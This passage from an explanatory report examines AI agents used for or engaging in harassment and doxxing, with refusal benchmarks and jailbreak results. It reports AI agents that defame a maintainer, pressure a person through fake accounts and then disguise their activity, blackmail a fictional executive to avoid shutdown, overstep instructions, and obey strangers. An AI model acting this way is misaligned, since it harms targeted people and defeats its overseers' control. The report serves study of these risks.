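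For a campaign, the change from turn to turn matters more than the totals, because a model that drifts back towards politeness is less useful for harassing someone over several days than one that gets worse with every reply. The researchers tracked this change in the runs with memory and with one of the planning attacks. Without retraining, Llama's rate of insults fell from about 41% of first turns to 13% of fifth turns. After retraining, it rose from 42% to 68%. Gemini's rate rose from about 48% to 73% without any retraining.

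Most of the abuse was insults and hostile language. Sexual harassment stayed below 5% in every setting, and the researchers suggest that developers have trained their models harder against sexual and racial abuse than against ordinary insults. Retraining undid some of this training in Llama, where abuse about race, culture or sexuality rose from 9% of conversations to 41%. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain an open-weight model in private, whereas retraining Gemini requires Google's service.

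The simulation differs greatly from a real campaign. The simulated victim always answered, but a real target may block the sender or stop replying, and the agent would then have to find another way to reach them. The agents also had no tools and no accounts to lose. Flooding a victim with messages appeared in at most 6% of conversations, but this is very weak evidence about how often it would happen in a real campaign, since two agents that take turns can hardly flood each other. Both models are also old. Newer ones may refuse more often, but they can probably also write more hurtful messages when they comply.

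The effect of a longer conversation extends beyond harassment. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared requests that stated a harmful aim all at once with conversations in which a simulated user pursued the same aim over several turns, basing each message on the assistant's previous answer. All three assistants tested produced far more harmful material in the conversations, including those that had looked robust when given the whole request. Developers who test only single requests will therefore tend to overestimate how safe a model is with a patient user.

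But patience alone doesn't identify an abuser. *HRGuard* (2026) contains 1,000 five-turn dialogues about manipulation in relationships, some of which involve repeated contact. Half keep the wording of their source, and the rest paraphrase it to test whether a safeguard depends on particular phrases. Some dialogues come from an attacker who asks for more and more practical help, and others from a victim who wants to understand the pressure, document it or plan a way out. A request to put six months of messages in order by date could come from a woman preparing a complaint or from the man harassing her.

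### How common directed harassment is

In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both directed and unintentional cases to become more common. He linked to one example, the agent that attacked a software volunteer. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator had set it up to write scientific code.

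There are general public catalogues of harms involving AI. One of them, the AI Incident Database, has an entry on the performer whose name Grok revealed. But these catalogues usually include an incident only after someone has reported it publicly, and many targets of harassment would rather not draw more attention to themselves.

A survey can reach people who never went to a journalist. Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) surveyed 10,000 women in the United States in January 2026, and 27% said they had experienced online abuse. Only about 1% reported AI impersonation, deepfakes, or AI-assisted stalking or monitoring. But nearly 10% of the women who had experienced abuse, or almost 3% of the whole sample, said bots or AI had targeted them.

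The two figures cover different things, because "bots or AI" includes simple scripts that don't use language models, as well as automated messages, which the list behind the 1% leaves out. Both figures also depend on the women's judgment of what was behind the abuse, and Incogni concedes that victims may not be able to tell. A victim might mistake a person for a bot, or an agent with five accounts for five people. The second mistake becomes more likely as agents improve, so a survey could miss the most effective campaigns.

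Incogni sells a service that removes personal data, so it benefits if women worry about AI harassment. That makes its description of such harassment as "rare" more credible. The women answered the survey between 8 and 16 January, before the doxxing agent appeared on Soyjak Party and months before Meta released Muse and OpenAI released dots. The survey is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure how common directed harassment by agents is now.

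More than 40% of the women who reported abuse said it came from someone they knew personally. Such a person often already knows the target's address, so an agent that keeps writing abuse is more useful to them than one that finds the address. About 60% reported abuse from strangers, for whom researching the target used to be an obstacle.

There is also some evidence that hostile groups are slow to adopt AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that extremists are getting better at using AI but remain well behind cybercriminals in sophistication and scale. Open Measures similarly thought in September that AI doxxing had hardly spread beyond Soyjak Party.

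The documented cases came to light because Grok posts in public, the forum's members discussed their tools openly, and the FBI obtained a suspect's prompts. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and doesn't boast about it would not appear in any of these records. The cases prove that people use models to find addresses, compile reports for harassers and make sexual images of a stalking victim. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how much of the harassment would have happened anyway.

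None of them documents a case in which one person set an agent on a target and the agent then ran several accounts, answered replies and continued for days. Every part of such a campaign already works to some degree, so someone has very likely tried it. The companies could find out more easily than outside researchers. X could count how often people ask Grok for a private person's address and how often they get one, and providers of agents could check how many scheduled jobs repeatedly message someone who has never replied.

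## Exposure and attacks that no user asked for

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a long post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. This is the best-documented attack by an agent on a particular person, and the agent's operator denies ordering it. People still disagree about how much the agent did on its own. If it acted without instructions, people may become targets even if they have no human enemies.

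### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had sent the project a surge of poor contributions, so its maintainers accepted new code only if a human could show that they understood it. MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, proposed a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request, a decision he describes as routine on his blog, The Shamblog.

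The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with Shambaugh's full name in the title. It had gone through his contributions to the project and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. The post claimed that he felt threatened by AI, called the rejection prejudice and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider web for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed lessons from the quarrel, including "Research is weaponizable".

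Shambaugh works under his own name, and he does not say that the post revealed any secrets. The post was therefore closer to defamation than to doxxing, although the agent did the kind of research that doxxing requires.

The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It continued to submit code to other projects and, as far as Shambaugh could tell, did not attack anyone else.

Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared for this. He knew the author was an agent, not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had already removed his details from data brokers, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. Even so, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. A reporter at Ars Technica then used AI while covering the story and published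 quotations that Shambaugh had never said, and the outlet apologised. He also worries that an employer's chatbot might find the post and describe him as prejudiced.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Shamblog reproduces much of the operator's statement. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

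The operator had told the agent to create scheduled tasks for almost everything, including checking for mentions of itself, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work, because they preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

The operator claims they didn't order the attack or read it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running and has not explained why.

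The blog probably made a large difference. Without it, the agent might have left an angry comment under the rejected request, where few people outside the project would have seen it. The operator had asked for frequent posts and did not review them, so the agent could publish an attack the same way it published a progress report.

OpenClaw also gives the model a personality file at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Other instructions encouraged strong opinions and free speech, but also directed the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

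We don't know who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator says they don't know when the lines about standing firm and about free speech appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably supplied several lines and the agent then changed or added others.

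### Autonomous, directed or faked

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent attacked without instructions to do so** | 75% | It worked day and night, wrote faster than a person could and apologised soon afterwards | Only the operator has the messages that could confirm it |
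| **The operator ordered or approved the attack** | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and took six days to come forward | The operator had little reason to expect that the post would attract attention |
| **A person posed as an agent** | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and people do pose as agents elsewhere | One person could hardly have kept up the activity |

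The most concrete evidence is the agent's GitHub activity. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this period, which also included the original code request and the apology. Shambaugh sees this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The 59 hours are strong evidence against a person posing as an agent, because people have to sleep. But an agent ordered to attack someone can also work through the night, and the operator could have given the order at any point. If the activity pattern ruled out an impostor completely and fitted the other two explanations equally well, Shambaugh's probabilities for them would only change from 75% and 20% to 79% and 21%.

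The speed of the research and writing also shows only that a model wrote the post, not whether someone asked for it. The apology is somewhat better evidence that nobody did, because a person using the agent to provoke people would have had less reason to publish one. The agent also wrote on GitHub that its operator's guidance came only after the attack, but it claimed in the same comment that it had deployed itself, so its account isn't reliable.

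Some readers found the evidence for autonomy too weak. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to the story, and one reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. He compared AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for what someone writes with it. A reader of The Shamblog thought the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts. She suspected that the operator had identified with the character and taken the rejection personally.

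The motive may also have been financial, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thinks its creators were more likely unrelated opportunists. He also cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

The sceptics are right that the operator's denial proves little. The full log of messages to the agent would be much better evidence, but the operator has not published it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a real-world warning sign in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and say that the agent wanted to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. That motive is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little to future targets, because an agent that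 can carry out such an attack on its own can also do it on request.

### The address that Muse gave to a buyer

An agent can also expose someone during a task that involves no conflict. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing about the visit.

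Robb had entered the address in his Marketplace profile as a place to collect goods. He had also given Muse an "always allow" permission, but told Grantham-Philips that he had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Permissions don't explain why Muse suggested, for another item, that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the agent's error without further comment.

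Giving a buyer the address is a normal part of such a sale. Robb would probably have given it out himself, but only after agreeing on a time when he would be home. Muse had a reason to share the address, but did not first check that he was expecting anyone. It made this worse by falsely telling a stranger that he was there.

This was not doxxing, because Muse gave the address to one person for an ordinary purpose. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, the same mistake could be as dangerous as publishing the address, because the former partner could pose as a buyer. Robb and the buyer made amends, but Robb pointed out that a more vulnerable person could have been in the same position.

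Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had read notifications on his computer, including private messages, without permission. Meta says this can happen only if the user turns on two separate settings, but Aten says he did not grant those permissions.

### Pressure on a maintainer during a safety test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a more deliberate effort against a real person in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network.

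AISI left the agents' internet access on and turned off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Its staff did not tell the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people, because they had not thought models trained to behave well would need these instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

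In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then opened several fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

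Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer only because the maintainer was blocking its plan. But several accounts pushing the same demand can look much like coordinated harassment to the recipient. The case also shows that an agent can sometimes get its own accounts, which would otherwise be one of the harder parts of a campaign. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

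### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have believed they were characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by restarting the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. Another model simulated the results of all tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet.

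An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model whether an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

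After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet in all 25 runs with all 16 edits, it went on with the attack when it continued the task. The researchers counted preparations as well as completed actions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

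Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers suspect this is partly because it recognised the test.

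Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any written reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 also used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among real programmers.

All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". The term fits the pattern, but the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and a bad argument is easier to notice when its conclusion is false. They also had to rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what produced its behaviour.

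To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% |
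| **Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5** | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

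When Opus 5 stopped, it mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so it might attack more often where accounts are easier to get. These figures come from hacking challenges and don't measure how often an agent doing office work would pressure someone.

### Agents that take instructions from strangers

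An agent can also expose someone at the request of a person other than its operator. The operator doesn't want this and may never find out. The outsider can simply send the agent a message, without having to hide the instructions as in a prompt injection.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with the six OpenClaw agents described earlier, two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also message it, and some of the researchers impersonated the owners.

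In the study's 11 cases, agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and passed libellous claims to other agents. In one case, a conflict over confidentiality led an agent to disable its own email client because it had no tool for deleting the message. It did not properly check whether the information was gone. Other agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

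Language models receive everything as text, so they can have trouble telling their owner's requests from a stranger's. Both end up in the model's prompt, and a display name doesn't prove who sent a message. The model has to judge from the conversation who is allowed to ask for what, and a stranger who sounds plausible can mislead it.

Suppose a friend of Tom Reed, the invented nurse, has an agent that manages her inbox. A stranger emails her that Reed's colleagues are planning a surprise for him and need his new address. The agent finds the address in an old email and sends it to the stranger without the friend having decided to share it. Reed himself has never used an agent.

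The study doesn't measure how often such a request would succeed. The researchers were looking for failures, and one success was enough to demonstrate a weakness. In other cases, the agents refused to help forge an email, rejected one attempt at manipulation and recognised malicious instructions that someone had sent to several agents at once.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Before the attack on Shambaugh, Anthropic had tested whether agents would use private information against someone without being told to. In one 2025 experiment, a model had access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that a man called Kyle planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often blackmailed him to avoid the shutdown, though nobody had told them to.

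Some models exposed the affair instead of making a threat. According to a summary by one of the researchers, quoted by thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude wrote to Kyle's wife and Gemini sent the incriminating emails to the whole company. If Kyle had been real, this would have been what Douglas calls delegitimizing doxxing, the release of intimate facts that discredit a person.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The model learned a damaging secret about the same person who threatened it, which suggested that the secret would matter. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts until they worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shambaugh notes that Anthropic itself called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

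The experiments were meant to show that a model could blackmail someone without being asked, and an artificial situation is enough to show that. The artificiality is a convincing objection to using the results to estimate how often agents will blackmail people, which the experiments weren't designed to measure. The same prompts also worked unchanged on four models from other companies, so the results did not depend on a quirk of one model.

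Claude blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had merely been playing along with an obvious story. But the researchers did not control what Claude concluded, so whatever led it to one conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed Kyle.

Mythos 5, by contrast, often attacked targets that it claimed were simulated. The two results are compatible, because a model that suspects a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well, but it may see no one to protect if it treats its target as a character in a hacking game. We therefore can't judge whether people are safer only from whether an agent believes its situation is real.

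The researcher quoted by thezvi said such behaviour had not appeared in real use because agents at that time could usually read emails but not send them, and needed a person's approval to act. Neither restriction applied to MJ Rathbun, which published posts that its operator had not reviewed.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in 2026 Lynch and colleagues found other failures in simulations. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was hiding from his investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In some runs it helped him. In another run, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned the investors.

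Many people would approve of the warning, which resembles the justified exposure that Douglas defends. But the agent had seen only the files on one laptop. In a real case, the payment might have had an innocent explanation that nobody had written down, and the agent would have accused an honest man in front of his investors. Lynch and colleagues caution that they deliberately searched for failures, so their results do not show how common such behaviour is.

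### Why agents might do this

AISI attributes its incident to the agent trying to complete its task. A difficult task may encourage a model to look for methods its operator would never approve, and the faulty instructions made this task seem impossible in some runs. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task. Their evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training.

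Pursuit of a goal explains the attack on Shambaugh less well. Publicly insulting a maintainer is a poor way to get code accepted and is likely to make other maintainers wary of the contributor. The agent may have been trying to shame him into changing his mind, but it may also have been imitating how people quarrel online.

Models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints by people who felt unfairly excluded. The attack closely follows the pattern of those complaints, with talk of gatekeeping and a theory about the other person's insecurity. As a reader of The Shamblog pointed out, the agent would not need hurt feelings to produce such a response. It would only need to continue the argument in a familiar way and use its tools to publish the result.

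Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the blackmail. Parameter, a news site, quotes the company as saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models on stories about AIs that behave well helped reduce misbehaviour. This shows that stories can change what a model does, but not that they caused the blackmail. Imitation also explains the style of the attack on Shambaugh better than why it happened, since most people whose code is rejected don't publish an attack.

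MJ Rathbun's personality file could explain why it attacked, since an agent told to hold strong opinions and never stand down is more likely to treat a rejection as a fight. But combative instructions can't be necessary for every attack of this kind, because AISI describes none in its test. Someone could measure their effect on MJ Rathbun by running the same agent many times with and without those lines. Repeating the original conditions exactly would require knowing which of the operator's models wrote the post and what the file contained at the time.

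Missing context is the most likely explanation for Muse's mistake. Muse had an address, a buyer who asked for it and general permission to act, but it may have had no information about whether Robb was at home or wanted visitors that night. Similarly, the agents that obeyed strangers couldn't reliably tell who was entitled to an answer.

Missing context does not seem to be the only cause of the harm. In AISI's replay, the most direct test of this, the added facts changed how Mythos 5 described the maintainer but hardly changed what it did. Better information would probably have helped Muse more, provided that it recognised when to request it. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could carry out tasks such as sending email but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision back to their owner.

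## What models refuse, and where refusals fail

Anyone who wants an agent to find or harass a person needs a language model that will comply. The provider, the company that trains the model or serves it to customers, can try to stop the abuse by setting rules for users, training the model to decline, adding separate filters and watching accounts for misuse. All of these measures depend on recognising a harmful request, and a request to look someone up rarely shows why the user wants the information.

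### Rules, training, classifiers and account checks

Usage rules set out what customers may not do with a model. In 2024, Anthropic's rules forbade customers to "coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group" (quoted in *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). They also forbade spreading misleading information about a person, which would cover an invented accusation. Such rules give the provider grounds to close an account and help its staff decide which requests the model should learn to decline, but they don't change the model's behavior by themselves. They also fit the later stages of abuse better than the earlier ones. For example, sending 40 hostile messages to Tom Reed, the invented nurse, is plainly harassment, but finding his address may not be.

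Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to continue text. They give it harmful requests, and people or another model rate its answers. Further training reinforces highly rated kinds of answers, including refusals. The model becomes more likely to decline requests that resemble the ones in its training, but it has no list of rules to consult, so it may still help when a similar request is worded differently or arrives in a different setting.

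A classifier is a separate model that reads the request or the answer and can block either one, whatever the main model would have done. Providers can also attach different safeguards to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

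Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned in February 2025 and attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. They had also used it to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. Programmers and translators make requests like these every day, so checking each request separately would probably have missed their purpose. But monitoring usually detects misuse only after the model has helped, and by then a target's address may already be online.

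### The same sentence from two people

Suppose a man writes to an assistant with web access: "My ex moved out in March with our daughter. Find out where they're living now." He may have a court order that gives him weekends with the child, and his former wife may have left without telling him or the court. Or he may have beaten his wife for years until she took the child into hiding. The request, the searches and the address they turn up are the same in both cases.

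The assistant could ask why he wants to know. Either man would probably answer that he is worried about his daughter, and this could be true of both. Bayes' rule shows how little such an answer helps:

odds of danger after the answer = odds before × P(answer | dangerous) / P(answer | honest)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who send this request are dangerous. If 80% of the dangerous people and 90% of the others say they are worried, that answer lowers the chance that someone is dangerous from 5% to about 4.5%. A threat earlier in the conversation would be far more informative. If dangerous people were 30 times as likely to have made one, it would raise the chance from 5% to 61%. But anyone who is planning ahead will leave out the threat.

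If 5% of the people asking are dangerous, refusing everyone turns away 19 honest people for each dangerous one. That may still be the right policy for this request, because a refusal only delays the honest father, who can go back to the court, while an answer could get the violent man's wife killed. The assistant could also explain how to apply to the court, which would help the father without revealing an address.

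For other look-ups, refusal does more harm than good. A journalist may want to know who is behind a company that sells fake medicine, and a woman may want to check whether the man she is about to meet has a conviction for violence. Employers check applicants' qualifications, landlords check tenants, and people look for brothers they haven't seen in 20 years. Most of these people cannot get the information through a court, and they usually pose little threat to the person they are looking up.

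A provider could base refusals on the kind of information requested instead of guessing at the user's purpose. The assistant would give a stranger's professional record, for example, but not a private person's current address or daily movements. This rule is crude, but users couldn't get around it by lying about their purpose. The assistant would also refuse a woman who needs to know whether the man she fled has moved to her town. The volunteers who read dossiers about themselves didn't agree on a policy either.

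Refusing may still protect someone's privacy when every fact is already public. Paleka and colleagues recount that in 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was public, but a search engine that gathers such items can intrude on someone's privacy in a way that the separate pages do not.

### Early tests of chat models and agents

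In 2024, researchers testing models noticed that they refused less when they had tools. Those models are now out of date, but the tests are still the clearest account of the problem.

Andriushchenko and colleagues gave models the malicious tasks in AgentHarm along with simulated tools, which return prepared results and affect nobody outside the test. They also wrote similar requests that a model could answer in plain chat. The table shows how often each model refused when nobody tried to get around its training.

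| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Failures to refuse matter more than refusals, even for the Claude models, where the gap between chat and agent use looks small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to refuse 4.5% of the requests in chat and 11.4% as an agent, more than twice as many.

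*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Its test, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful behaviours, most of them on imitation websites. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% when it controlled a browser. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they would have worked.

Part of this gap may come from the wording. Chat requests were often vague, so the researchers added details to make them usable in a browser. For example, a request to write blackmail became a request to write it and send it to a particular address. AgentHarm's standing instructions to fulfil the request and not ask follow-up questions may also have encouraged compliance, although a careful assistant should ask when a look-up request is unclear.

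Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to refuse anything malicious or illegal. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. GPT-4o must therefore have been able to identify many of the tasks it had carried out as malicious, but its training had not made it refuse them reliably when it had tools. A company that offers an agent to the public can easily add such an instruction, but someone who sets up an agent to harass people will leave it out.

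Refusals also became much rarer with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. The jailbreak had worked on chatbots and needed only small changes for agents.

An agent may refuse too late. Some agents in AgentHarm refused only after several tool calls. In a chat, a late refusal can still withhold the important part of an answer, but if an agent has already posted someone's address, refusing to write the next message leaves the address online.

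### The hard cases that tests leave out

AgentHarm includes an online stalking task in which the agent receives the name, email and home address of an invented man, with instructions to threaten him, publish his details and urge others to join in. The harmless version has the same man, address and six tools, but the agent is instructed to thank him and praise his work. In both versions, the agent sends an email, finds his account, replies to his posts and writes about him on two platforms.

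This task is a good test of whether a model pays attention to what a request asks for, but it doesn't test judgment, because the harmful version uses the word "stalk" and asks for threats. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately chose openly malicious tasks and left out those with both good and bad uses. Hussain notes that SocialHarmBench, a later benchmark that covers surveillance, also excludes requests that might be innocent.

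Nobody can score a refusal without knowing whether the model should have refused, so refusal rates come mostly from requests that make a harmful purpose obvious. A competent stalker would hide that purpose. A model that refuses 95% of the obvious requests could still help with nearly every request for an address that shows no sign of harmful intent.

The harmless tasks have the same weakness in reverse, because the researchers wrote them to avoid refusals. Models almost never refused them, but that doesn't show that safety training has few drawbacks. A fairer test would include someone asking for help finding a violent former partner's address to get a restraining order. The relationship dialogues in HRGuard, which come from both victims and attackers, are closer to what this test would need.

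### What has changed since 2024

Tests from 2025 gave very different refusal rates for the same model. *SafeArena* (2025), another set of tasks for web agents, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct harmful requests, compared with 85.2% in the main AgentHarm test. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely refused even when a request contained offensive language. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a model used on its own refused every malicious task, but failed to refuse 46.6% of them as part of a web agent. Refusal rates therefore depend on the tasks and the software around the model as much as on the model.

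Tests by Gupta and colleagues and by Cartagena and Teixeira found that, as of 2026, at least smaller models still used tools to carry out requests that they had refused in words.

The evidence suggests that models often don't refuse requests to deanonymize people. In tests by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 seldom pointed out the person who appeared in two small tables when asked an innocent question. When asked outright to identify the person, it did so in up to 19 of 20 cases. The tables were made up for the test, so complying harmed nobody. But a user could ask the same question about real records, and the model would have little basis for distinguishing them from invented ones.

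Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from real interviews, and 22 of the searches ended in a refusal or without an answer. They count the two outcomes together, so refusals stopped at most two thirds of the searches and perhaps far fewer.

Hussain tested the version of ChatGPT that the public used between March and May 2026. The test had 110 requests in seven categories, including one for profiling, locating or unmasking individuals. Half the requests stated the task in plain language and half used a jailbreak. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. The two halves described different tasks, so the difference in results doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks helped.

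Hussain chose the requests to show the range of harmful answers, and warns that the rates from any fixed set describe only that set. The 33 successes therefore don't mean that ChatGPT helps with 60% of all surveillance requests. Some requests were for ordinary technical work, such as a face recognition system for several cameras, which a shop or an airport might want. ChatGPT had no tools in this test, so it could explain how to watch someone but couldn't do it.

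Reading every answer in full showed that ChatGPT sometimes stated a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions or working code, with a short ethical warning. It rarely mentioned a policy or suggested a less intrusive way to do the task. Counting refusals by searching for apologies would score such an answer as safe. AgentHarm avoids this by counting an answer as a refusal only if it contains no help.

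### What providers report about their own models

Providers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. These tests may be better evidence, because a provider can test a model before release and see how its classifiers respond.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, Anthropic describes multi-turn tests for tracking and surveillance, which it had updated to keep up with how abusers behave. It judged the model's overall performance comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests at least cover the right harm, and several turns give the model more evidence about a user's purpose than a single request. But a comparison with the previous model doesn't show how often the assistant would help someone find a person who is hiding from them.

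In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the results on its usage rules as mixed compared with Mythos 5, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at refusing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists malicious influence campaigns among the topics the November card covers under agentic safety. Like harassment, these campaigns need many messages and often many accounts, but they usually aim to persuade the public, whereas a harasser may need to reach only one person.

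Another difficulty is that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2. Researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

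These audits examined the model's general behaviour, so the 43% doesn't apply to requests for someone's address. It is still a reason to doubt any refusal rate from a test that looks artificial. If a model refuses partly because it suspects a test, it will refuse less in ordinary use. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. One remedy, available only to providers, would be to compare test results with refusals in a sample of real conversations about private people.

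### Limits that better training won't remove

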